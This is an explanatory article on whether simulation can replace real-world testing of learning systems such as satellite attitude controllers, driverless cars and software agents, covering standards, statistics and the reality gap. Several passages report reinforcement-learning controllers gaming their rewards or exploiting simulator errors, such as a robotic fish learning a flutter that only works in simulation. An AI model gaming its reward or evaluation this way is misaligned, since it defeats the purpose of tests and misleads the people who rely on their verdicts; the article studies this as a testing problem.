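# Can simulation stand in for real-world testing of learning AI systems?

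## What it means for a simulation to replace a real test

Simulation-based testing means running a system inside a computer model of the place where it will work and recording what it does. Engineers rely on it heavily for learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. These include spacecraft controllers, driverless cars and language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or making purchases on a person's behalf). Real tests of such systems are slow and can hurt people, and in space they are often impossible before the mission. The question is how far a simulated test can replace a real one, that is, whether someone who has only the simulated result can justifiably draw the conclusion that the real test would have supported.

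One example is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite that reached an orbit about 520 kilometres up in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that turns it to face a commanded direction using three reaction wheels, small motor-driven flywheels that turn the satellite one way as they spin up the other way. Controllers of this kind usually follow a formula that an engineer tunes by hand. This one is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In training, it sent wheel commands to a simulated satellite for hundreds of millions of steps and received a numerical reward for pointing well. Every second, the trained network reads the pointing error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and local magnetic field, and returns three wheel commands.

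Before its first successful flight test, on 30 October 2025, the network had learned everything it could do from a simulated satellite. A separate safety program would switch the network off if the real satellite spun too fast. This kind of safeguard, called runtime assurance, limits the damage a bad controller can do but doesn't show that the controller is good, so any reason to expect the network to work well had to come from the simulation.

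### The system and its world

Testers seldom need a model of a neural network to test it in simulation, because they can run the network itself. The common doubt that anyone can model a network faithfully therefore rarely matters, even though it is largely true that nobody fully understands what a network has learned. InnoCube's network is a file of about 105 kilobytes that holds its layout and the numbers it acquired in training, and the same file can drive a simulated satellite or the real one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle. The simulator sends an observation in the format of spacecraft telemetry, the actual autonomy software returns an action, and the simulator calculates the resulting state.

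In some early tests of driverless cars, however, the driving logic is itself only a computational model. The same network running on a different computer is also not quite the same system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that behaviour also depends on timing and on how the programs on board pass messages to one another. InnoCube has time to spare, because its processor needs about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle to run the network. A controller with a tighter schedule might behave differently on a fast desktop machine than on its onboard processor.

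The world that the system meets is the hard part to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) splits a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the steering and braking, and the computer with its driving software. Most of these components are part of the car's body or its surroundings. For robots, *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce badly.

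The simulation must also be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change its later inputs. If a satellite overshoots its target, for example, its next reading shows the overshoot and the satellite has to correct it. A replay of recorded inputs cannot respond in this way. Hobbs and colleagues criticize traditional spacecraft testing because it often feeds pre-recorded data to the software, which checks that the code runs but does not show where a series of decisions would take the vehicle.

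### Frozen systems and continuing learning

Running the actual software in a simulation removes the need to model the system only while the software stays the same. A learning system meets this condition if it is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change once it is in use. Hobbs and colleagues describe trained spacecraft controllers as typically both frozen and deterministic, so identical observations produce identical actions.

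Continuing learning covers every change in a system's behaviour after release, whether through retraining, online adaptation or stored memory. In a mild case, the InnoCube team flew one version of a network, retrained it on the ground to keep the satellite's rotation within 20 degrees per second, and then flew the new version. Each version was frozen while in use, but testing the first did not test the second. Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to move from training on the ground alone, to periodic updates from the ground, and then to training on board, but their framework does not cover how to verify continuous learning in orbit.

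Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its parameters stay fixed, for example when it reads notes from earlier sessions before starting a new task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls for additional evaluation of systems that retain memory, covering how well they recover from errors and how well people can govern them.

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People who call a learning system unpredictable may mean that its outputs are random, that small changes in input disrupt its behavior, that its developers can't explain it, or that it finds solutions nobody expected. A system can have any of these properties without the rest, and simulation handles some of them much better than others.

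Randomness is the easiest to pin down. Given the same input twice, a language model will often produce two different answers, because it draws each word from a set of weighted options. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the effect by running each of T tasks K times and recording the share of successes, p, for each task. Their score for consistency of outcome is the average over tasks of

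(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task on which the agent always fails also scores 1, because the measure is designed to capture repeatability, while other metrics cover accuracy.

Even a fully deterministic system can be sensitive to small changes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or one that breaks when a database returns its columns in another order. To measure robustness to such changes, they divide the success rate after the change by the success rate before it and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

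Opacity is a separate problem because it concerns whether people can explain what the system does. A thousand simulated manoeuvres of the InnoCube network yield a thousand trajectories but no explanation of why the network produced any of them. Testers can reasonably do without an explanation under the conditions they tested, but the behaviour they observed is a weak guide to other conditions. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and to fail beyond them, and without an explanation testers have little else with which to predict what the network will do there.

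A network trained on a reward will find whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designers foresaw or intended. Scoring well on the reward formula while defeating its purpose is usually called reward hacking. When Djebko and colleagues strengthened the penalty on fast rotation, they also added a penalty on abrupt changes of wheel command, to keep the network from earning reward by jerking the wheels from one extreme to the other.

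Repeated simulated runs can measure randomness and sensitivity directly, but the figures hold only for the tasks and simulator that produced them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge among the things that can change a ranking of agents. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that some simulators give different outcomes on repeated runs, which a careless tester could mistake for randomness in the system being tested. Repeated runs do not make the system less opaque. They may turn up unforeseen solutions, sometimes many, but they don't show how many remain, and they can never reveal a solution that depends on a feature of the real world the simulator lacks.

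### "Human-like" behaviour

Some of the unease about testing AI in simulation comes from the belief that an AI behaves like a person and that nobody can simulate a person. In *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues (2021) show why "human-like" is an awkward standard. An appendix on far-future systems discusses the Total Turing Test, which a machine passes when its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. They observe that a machine would therefore have to show the irrational, emotional, random or even erratic behaviour that people sometimes show. They contrast this with a rational agent that follows a well-defined moral code without such aberrations.

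The same document also breaks trust into measurable facets. Consistency is whether the system behaves similarly in similar situations, and predictability is whether people can say beforehand what it will probably do. The other facets are reliability, alignment with human goals, and the division of responsibility between people and machines. A machine erratic enough to pass the Total Turing Test would presumably do badly on consistency and predictability. (Rabanser and colleagues instead use "predictability" to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success.) The NASA document is ethics guidance from 2021 and reports no experiments, so it cannot establish how well any test works. But it does show that being human-like and being trustworthy are separate aims, which may conflict.

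Human-like behaviour in the system under test adds less difficulty than one might expect. If the simulation runs the actual software, it also reproduces any erratic behaviour the software has. Human behaviour does have to be modelled in the simulated pedestrians, drivers and users that the system meets.

### The ladder of tests

Simulated and real tests are the two ends of a range. Hobbs and colleagues describe the steps between them for spacecraft, and each step replaces part of the model with the real thing it represents.

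At the lowest level of testing, everything except the autonomy software is simulated. The first simulations use textbook equations of motion and take little enough computing that engineers can search thousands of cases for failures. Later simulations add details such as the maximum torque of a reaction wheel, and engineers check them against spacecraft data. In processor-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the flight computer while the rest of the satellite remains simulated, and timing problems begin to appear. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds other real equipment. In Hobbs and colleagues' set-up, the flight computer commands a real attitude-control board, which drives real reaction wheels, and a separate computer calculates how the satellite would have moved.

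Physical emulation goes further by adding real motion. A mock satellite may float almost without friction on an air bearing, or ride on a robotic arm that follows a simulated orbit at reduced scale. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, an error of a centimetre becomes one of ten metres, so the setup severely tests how the software handles noise. The most realistic test is the field test, which for a satellite means testing in orbit.

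The number of tests falls quickly as testing moves from simulation toward flight. Hobbs and colleagues tested their pointing controller in thousands of simulations with the textbook equations, ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests before the flight. They skipped emulation, mainly because the controller used no cameras or other perception.

Carmakers use a similar series of test stages, including one called vehicle-in-the-loop, in which a real car reacts to virtual traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against inferring too much from these labels, because they don't specify which components are real. For example, a physical computer may be processing synthetic camera images. Physical tests can also be unrepresentative. A small model car has real sensors and motors, but its success does not by itself establish anything about a full-size vehicle.

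Measurements from hardware tests and from flight can also be used to build and refine a simulator. Djebko and colleagues recorded the noise of InnoCube's gyroscopes and magnetometers on a ground copy of the satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber, increased it by a factor of 1.2 and added it to the simulator. After launch, they used telemetry to refine the simulated satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning about each axis). A simulator built this way reflects a good deal of the real system, but only the properties that someone thought to measure.

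### Fidelity, validity and the ways a verdict can mislead

Drawing on software-testing standards, Chur and colleagues describe a test case as having a starting state, an input, an expected outcome and a state to check afterwards. These produce a verdict, which is a pass or fail for a single run or a failure rate over many. For a simulation to replace a real test, its verdict must also hold in the real test.

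Fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. For example, simulated rain may match a real shower in millimetres per hour but have drops of the wrong size falling at the wrong speed. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore treats intensity, drops and spatial distribution as separate things to check.

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. For example, when InnoCube's wheels were switched on in orbit, they sometimes did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, whereas the simulated wheels had always responded immediately.

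*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) directly links higher fidelity to a smaller gap. This is fair as a rule of thumb, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that reducing one discrepancy does not establish that simulated and physical tests will agree in their verdicts, because that discrepancy may not have affected the verdict. For example, making a simulated car's road markings more realistic will not correct a wrong verdict caused by inaccurate brakes.

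A simulation is valid for a stated conclusion if it is accurate enough to support it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies defences against disguised uncrewed boats, using a simulation that combines recorded ship tracks with synthetic motion. The simulation is valid for choosing which checks on speed and approach deserve a more realistic test, but not for estimating how often a real defence would detect a real attack, and the study explicitly makes no such estimate. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) takes a similar position, based on established practice in certifying simulators, which requires enough fidelity for a declared use rather than the greatest possible realism.

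The conclusion also needs limits. A design envelope is the range of conditions and behaviour for which a system was designed and tested; for road vehicles the term is operational design domain. InnoCube's second network trained on simulated satellites whose moments of inertia varied by up to 15% about each axis. They began each manoeuvre turning at up to 5 degrees per second about each axis, so a satellite tumbling at 15 degrees per second would start outside the network's envelope. Engineers can easily state limits they chose, but limits are much harder to state when the simulator is itself a learned model that generates its world from training data. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* notes that the boundary is then statistical and depends on what the training data happened to contain.

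A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. It gives false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality. InnoCube's network kept control in flight, but if it had lost control during the delay before its wheels responded, its good record on simulated wheels would have been an example. A test gives a false alarm when a system fails in simulation but would not fail in reality. For example, a car might miss a pedestrian only because the simulator draws pedestrians badly, and engineers would then look for a defect that the car does not have. False confidence is usually more dangerous, but frequent false alarms also do harm because people learn to discount the simulator's warnings.

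The direct way to find out how often either happens is the paired test, which runs the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compares the verdicts. The best evidence that a simulation can replace real tests therefore comes from real tests. Much of the disagreement among the three positions on the question is about how much of that evidence is enough and how far it applies to cases without a real counterpart. Some people hold that simulation can replace real tests for stated claims, provided that its users have shown the simulator to be valid for each of them. Others hold that it cannot, because nobody can check a simulated world against conditions that nobody has met or imagined, and because a learning system may change after the test. A third group, including Hobbs and colleagues, treats simulation as one stage among several, used to find faults early and to set expectations that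 are then checked by hardware tests, field tests and monitoring in use.

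## The case that simulation can replace real tests

Supporters accept that validating a simulator takes real measurements, but argue that simulated runs can then supply most of the remaining evidence, including some that real tests could never provide. Driverless cars are their best example, because fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to measure how often it causes them.

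### How far a car would have to drive

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p must drive far enough that a car with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

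n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles, assuming nobody dies during the test. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, by their more general formula for tests with failures.

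Even a clean record of that length would show only that the car is probably no deadlier than human drivers. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, they would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. The task gets harder as cars get safer, because there are fewer failures to count.

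The problem is much less severe for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Their fleet could drive that far in about two months. A larger fleet would also shorten the tests: two thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in under eight months, though they would still need about 26 years to cover the 11 billion. Road tests can therefore support some safety claims before release, but hardly any about deaths.

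Lambertenghi and colleagues note that changes to the software can require new evidence, and how much presumably depends on the change. A new parking routine has little bearing on a car's motorway record, but retraining the network that recognises pedestrians could alter the car's behaviour almost anywhere. A developer that made a change like that every year would never finish a 12.5-year test of any version.

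In a simulator, how far a developer can test a car depends mostly on computing power. At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Running in parallel and in real time, 10,000 simulated cars would finish in about 46 days. The developer could drive the same distance again for the next version.

This arithmetic shows that road tests cannot supply the numbers, but it does not establish that simulation can. Kalra and Paddock want simulation and other new methods to supplement road tests, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even then. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent configuration changes make the problem worse. But it too recommends modelling as a way to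 "complement and improve live testing".

### Cases too dangerous to stage

Road tests also expose the public to the failures that testers are looking for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to other road users, so a test that might end with a car hitting a child has to happen elsewhere.

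Simulation can also take place on a test track, where the European Commission lets testers replace people and vehicles with soft targets and moving platforms. Its list of tests includes a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 kilometres per hour, a dummy cyclist crossing at 15, and a car in front that brakes hard to a standstill. Testers may also induce faults in the automated system to see how it responds.

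A test track offers much less variety than a simulator. Suppose a pedestrian test has five factors, such as the speed of the car and the light, and testers want to try ten settings of each. Testing all 100,000 combinations at ten minutes each would occupy the track day and night for almost two years. A simulator can run them in parallel without damaging any test dummies.

Spaceflight may have no equivalent of a test track. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) includes a five-level scale for how much a decision depends on a simulation. At the top level, called "controlling", there are no data from the real system in its real environment, none from a similar system, and no results from another model. Refusing to rely on the simulation then means deciding without any test evidence. This is a good reason to use the simulation, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate, and NASA's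 scale is partly meant to warn decision-makers how much risk they take by relying on it.

### Repeating a test exactly

No two real drives are the same. If a car that used to brake in time brakes late after a software update, the cause may be the update, or it may be the lower sun, colder tyres or a pedestrian who stepped out a little sooner. In a simulator, testers can restore all these conditions and change only the software. They can also keep the software fixed and make the pedestrian step out a tenth of a second earlier in each run until the car fails, which shows how much margin it had.

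Simulators do not always deliver this. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that used a neural network to recognise people and vehicles. The fully virtual test environment could process only about 57 seconds of driving in each minute, so delays built up during a run. Its timing also varied between runs, which made the tests unrepeatable.

This undermined regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. When a result changed, Ryan and colleagues could not assume that the new software was responsible. They concluded that only a simulator with strictly controlled timing would have solved the problem, but such a simulator was impractical with the off-the-shelf software they had.

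Their physical laboratory test also had problems. The cart drove on rollers indoors, facing panels that represented a person or a car. Because the room was small, the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop, and the cart's cameras then gave widely varying distance readings. Ryan and colleagues still thought a good simulator could be the better choice in some cases, since a physical setting close to the real one is complex and expensive to build. A simulator can also be more repeatable than any road test, and testers can easily check this by running the same case twice and comparing the results.

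### Accurate enough for the claim

Defenders of simulation argue that a simulator only has to be valid for the stated claim, even though none copies the whole world. If the claim is that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle on a dry road, the simulator must model the brakes, the tyres and the view of the obstacle accurately, but not the sound of the engine.

A simulator's errors can even be useful if they make the test harder than reality. If its brakes are known to be weaker than the real ones, a car that stops in time in simulation should have distance to spare on the road. InnoCube's simulated sensors also made the test harder, because they were noisier than the real ones. This method works only when the direction of the error is known, and it leads to more false alarms.

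Developers might define "accurate enough" as whatever is convenient for them. Standards guard against this by requiring developers to write down the claim and the simulator's limits before anyone relies on the results.

### NASA's procedure

NASA wrote its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, taking the accident investigators' findings into account. The current revision, approved in March 2024, contains 43 requirements. A companion handbook (NASA, 2026) adds guidance on applying them to AI models.

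Before building a simulation, developers record its intended use, including which parts of the real system it will represent and which decisions it will inform. They also set the criteria it must meet. They then verify the simulation by checking that it matches its specification, and validate it by comparing its results with those of the real system or an acceptable substitute. The domain of validation is the set of conditions in which the two agree well enough.

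At the end of development, the team uses this domain, together with the simulation's assumptions and known limits, to define the permissible uses. Anyone who later wants to run the simulation must record the proposed use and compare it with the permissible ones. NASA does not forbid other uses, but their results must carry a warning that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how that may have affected the results.

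NASA also requires separate assessments of the simulation and of the results. The assessment of the simulation covers the origin of its data, its verification and validation, the technical reviews, and how well the developers managed the work. The assessment of the results covers such matters as the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty, and whether small changes of input produce large changes of output. The standard illustrates each factor with a scale from 0 to 4 and warns against combining the scores, so good paperwork cannot make up for poor validation. For validation, the levels are:

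| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every output agrees with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation |
| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, across a significant part of that range |
| 2 | At least some important outputs agree with measurements of a representative system, at points within that range |
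| 1 | The design of the simulation suits a clearly stated problem, but nobody has yet compared its results with measurements |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

At levels 2 to 4, a more accurate simulation can replace the measurements if it has itself reached the same level. A satellite simulator that engineers had checked only against a ground copy of the satellite would probably reach level 2.

NASA sets no minimum level. The people responsible for a project choose their own thresholds and must report how the simulation did against them. The standard therefore exposes weak evidence but doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. The case for simulation also assumes substantial real testing, because someone has to measure the real system across its whole range before a simulation can be rated 4, the top level. Simulation then saves the far larger number of real runs that would be needed between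 and around the measured points.

### The European rules for vehicles

The European Union includes simulation in the legal approval of automated vehicles. One part of the European Commission's regulation covers the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", the simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate its driving system. The manufacturer has to document the components of the credibility assessment, and the official test report has an entry for the review of that assessment and of the manufacturer's methods and tools.

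However, a credible toolchain is not enough for approval. The European Commission allows evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, except any outside the vehicle's design envelope. The set includes at least five minutes of lane keeping, other vehicles cutting in, and obstacles that come into view only when the car in front swerves away.

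The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control even in untested conditions within the envelope. Simulation has the most room to replace real tests here, because no authority could witness every combination of speed, weather and traffic. The law thus accepts the argument from fitness for purpose for many individual conditions but not for the vehicle as a whole.

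The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for automated valet parking and left the rules on simulation unchanged. Similar requirements are spreading. The UN regulation on systems that assist a human driver with steering and speed includes principles for assessing the credibility of simulation tools. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft from the UN body that develops international vehicle rules, proposed similar principles for automated driving.

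### Whether simulated miles count as real ones

The main objection is that the formula behind the 275-million-mile figure works only if the test miles contain the same mix of situations as real driving. Suppose a car causes one death in every 500,000 miles of fog and none in clear weather. If 1% of real miles are foggy, its overall rate is two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. A 275-million-mile test with the real mix would almost certainly expose the problem, since the chance of seeing no deaths is about 0.4%. But if only 0.1% of the simulated miles are foggy, that chance rises to about 58%, so the car would probably pass even if the simulator reproduced fog perfectly.

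Defenders answer that developers can measure the mix of situations on real roads in far fewer miles than they would need to measure the death rate. The calculation that requires 96 deaths also applies to harmless events. If a situation arises once every 1,000 miles, developers can estimate its frequency to within 20% from about 96,000 miles of ordinary driving, if the occurrences are independent. They can then run extra simulations of the dangerous situations and weight the results by how often each situation occurs on real roads. Defenders can also point out that real test miles may have the wrong mix, since a fleet that drives only in a sunny city will provide little data about fog.

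The reply is convincing for common situations but less so for rarer ones. If a situation arises once in 100 million miles, measuring its frequency with the same precision takes 9.6 billion miles, slightly more than measuring the death rate for human driving would. Weighting also assumes that the simulated failure rate in each situation is close to the real one, and only paired tests can establish that.

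Defenders of simulation can make narrower claims that don't depend on how often each situation occurs. One such claim is that a car stops for a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour, within stated limits of speed and light. A simulator can support many claims like this if it is valid for each of them. Together, though, they do not give a death rate unless the list of situations is complete and someone knows how common each one is.

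## The case that simulation cannot replace real tests

Opponents doubt that anyone could complete such a list, because a simulator contains only what its builders knew to include. They also argue that a learning system can come to depend on a simulator's errors, and that its possible decisions are too many and too irregular for any sample to represent. Some add that the theory of computation shows it is impossible to foresee what a program will do. Few people defend all four claims, and several of the researchers who supply the arguments recommend simulation themselves.

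### What the builders left out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early description of false alarms and false confidence in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a December 1991 conference paper on how programs evolved in simulation might control real mobile robots. He warned that researchers could waste effort on problems that a real robot never meets, and that programs that worked on simulated robots could fail on real ones because real sensing and movement are hard to simulate.

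Brooks described a difficulty rather than an impossibility, and by the mid-1990s several groups had evolved controllers in simulation that worked on real robots. His warning also applies less to agents that work entirely in software. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as test beds. Testers can give a software agent a real operating system on an isolated machine, though they still have to simulate the people it will deal with.

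*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes a more general argument that nobody can show a model to be true unless the system it describes is closed, meaning that nothing outside the description can affect the outcome. Groundwater is not a closed system in the way a mathematical proof is, because nobody can measure how easily water passes through the rock at every point, and the climate that feeds the groundwater may change.

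A simulation can match measurements even when its model is wrong, so agreement with measurements doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a simulated satellite's reaction wheels produce 10% too little torque, and its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) is also 10% too low. Angular acceleration is torque divided by moment of inertia, so the errors cancel and every commanded turn matches the real satellite's. But an outside disturbance, such as torque from the Earth's magnetic field, would give the simulated satellite about 11% too much angular acceleration. Engineers who had compared only commanded turns would have no sign of this error.

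Oreskes and colleagues therefore say that observations can confirm a model but never verify it. The more numerous and varied the observations, the more strongly they confirm the model. They also cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of groundwater models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, even though some had matched past data well. Oreskes and colleagues add that the same limits no doubt apply to many artificial intelligence models.

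Part of this dispute is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some authors considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues would use "confirmation" for what NASA's standard calls validation. Someone can accept that no simulator is ever proved true and still rely on one for a limited claim.

Physical tests also fall short of proof. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that no general claim about the natural world can be certain, however much data supports it. A car that stops for a hundred pedestrians on a dry road in June may still hit one on ice in January. If lack of proof disqualified simulated tests, it would disqualify physical tests too.

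Even a few real tests can nevertheless supply a kind of information that no number of simulated ones can. A satellite in orbit has all its properties, including those that nobody has measured. InnoCube's flight exposed the delay in its wheels' response without anyone having to anticipate it, whereas more runs with the simulated wheels would not have revealed it. Real tests also have limits, since each can expose only what is present on the day, and a track test with a dummy pedestrian is itself partly a model.

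### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Training makes a simulator's errors more serious because it selects for high scores in the simulator, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a search compares 1,000 controllers that would all succeed 70% of the time in reality, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. The winner will almost certainly score close to 80%, because the search picks the controller whose success rate is most overestimated. Running the winner again in the same simulator will produce the same inflated score, since the error is built into the simulator and does not average out.

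Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, describe this process in a soft robotic fish whose tail is driven by a single motor. Their simulator calculates the force of the water from the fish's speed at that instant and ignores the swirls left by earlier strokes. For a tail beat of amplitude A and frequency f, the speed and thrust are

v = 2πfA, thrust ∝ v²

In the simulator, a stroke a quarter as wide and four times as fast gives the same thrust. A real fish depends on the swirling water and swims with large, visible strokes. When the network could command the motor directly, it learned a small, rapid flutter that the simulator rewarded but lay outside the range the team had checked. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the network made the strokes even smaller and raised their frequency. Smoothing the network's commands also raised the frequency.

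The team solved the problem by restricting the network to rhythmic strokes below a maximum frequency, set to match the range of their water measurements. The resulting controller steered the real fish in an outdoor pool without further tuning and came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 stationary targets. The case shows that training found a weakness in the simulator. Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail in real water, but the case doesn't document a real fish failing because of that weakness.

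Other robotics researchers have seen the same tendency. The 2025 review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* warns that controllers can perform very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling errors, which makes them dangerous to transfer to a real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes an experiment in which agents gained an unexpected advantage by exploiting the physics simulator.

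Retesting in the training simulator is circular, so defenders of simulation recommend a second simulator that someone else built, which is unlikely to have the same errors. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tried this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The training simulator was a neural network that predicted the robot's next state from the previous 32 states and joint commands, then used each prediction as input for the next.

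Singh trained new versions of this simulator on a published recording of the robot trotting. The recording contained no falls, so the part of the simulator meant to predict falls had no examples to learn from. A controller could therefore practise movements that would topple a robot without losing any reward. Singh then tested the controllers in a conventional, hand-built physics model, where those from every simulator trained from scratch fell over or stood still.

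The physics model did not fail every controller. The robot's published controller scored 0.942 in it, on a scale where perfect walking scores 1, while standing still scored 0.069. The published version of the learned simulator also produced controllers that walked. Its developers reported training it on 6 million recorded steps, whereas Singh's main training set had 7,991, so a shortage of data may explain much of the difference.

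Singh also adjusted 18 copies of the published simulator using data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted that model's behaviour more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced controllers that failed. Testing in the second simulator revealed these failures, which a check of short-term accuracy would have missed. But Singh used no real robot, so the audit shows that controllers can fail to transfer between simulations, not how often they would fail on hardware.

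A second simulator can also mislead. Simulators differ in how they calculate physics, so settings that engineers have tuned for one may not suit another (Morgenstein, 2026, *Too Much of a Good Thing*). A good controller might then fail because the second simulator is badly tuned. A flawed controller might pass if both simulators omit the same thing. For example, two satellite simulators with wheels that always responded would have agreed with each other, but both would have been wrong about InnoCube. Morgenstein proposes moving from one simulator to another and finally to the real robot.

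### The space of decisions

Engineers have long tested machines across a physical envelope, such as the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can fly. They test selected points and infer what happens between them, because an aircraft's response usually changes gradually. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers of autonomous systems have to explore a "decision envelope" instead, meaning the combinations of current inputs, stored memory, mission and possible actions that determine what the system chooses to do.

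The number of possible situations doubles with each true-or-false fact that a decision depends on. With 40 such facts, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a simulator that tested 10,000 every second would need about three and a half years to try them all. The size is a problem because similar situations don't always lead to similar decisions. Changing one fact may turn "brake" into "continue", so a pass in one case may reveal little about a nearly identical one. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that the space of combinations is too complex and nonlinear for the usual statistical methods to guarantee adequate coverage. They also expect that testers won't know how often each combination will occur in use, even when no enemy is trying to cause trouble.

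A verdict on a system's behavior also doesn't show what caused that behavior. Sparrow and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, writing while investigators were still examining the crash. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not tried to avoid the collision. It might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, misjudged their position, predicted that they would be clear of the road in time, or left the response to the human driver. Each explanation would call for a different repair. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record what a system perceives and how it reaches its choice, as well as what it does.

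All this is at least as great a problem for real tests, which sample far fewer decisions than simulated ones. For this reason, Sparrow and colleagues call modelling and simulation essential. They recommend concentrating the search where small changes in input produce large changes in output, and note that such tests can use quite crude models. A simple model of the weather may be enough to test a system's decisions, as long as the simulated sensor data are in the format the system requires.

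They also give a precedent for releasing systems that nobody can test exhaustively. The US military fields equipment containing explosives after analysts estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low for tests to measure. The decision rests on an argument that combines all the available evidence. The comparison is limited because engineers understand how an explosive works much better than how a large neural network reaches a decision.

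*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) explains why neither of the two main design methods can avoid so much testing by making the system correct from the start. In model-based engineering, developers state all the requirements first, divide them among the components and check each component against its share. This has worked for aircraft, but the open road produces too many hazards for anyone to list and counter in advance. One catalogue the paper cites already contains 176 types.

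Checking the components separately can also miss failures of the whole system. Sifakis and Harel imagine four driverless cars that reach a four-way stop at the same time. Each obeys the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so none ever moves.

Engineers can train one network to turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. This avoids writing a rule for every situation, but nobody can fully explain the network's choices or validate them rigorously. Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid in which learned components interpret the surroundings and conventional software makes the decisions. Engineers can then prove properties of the conventional part, assuming the learned part works correctly, but they still have to test how often that assumption holds.

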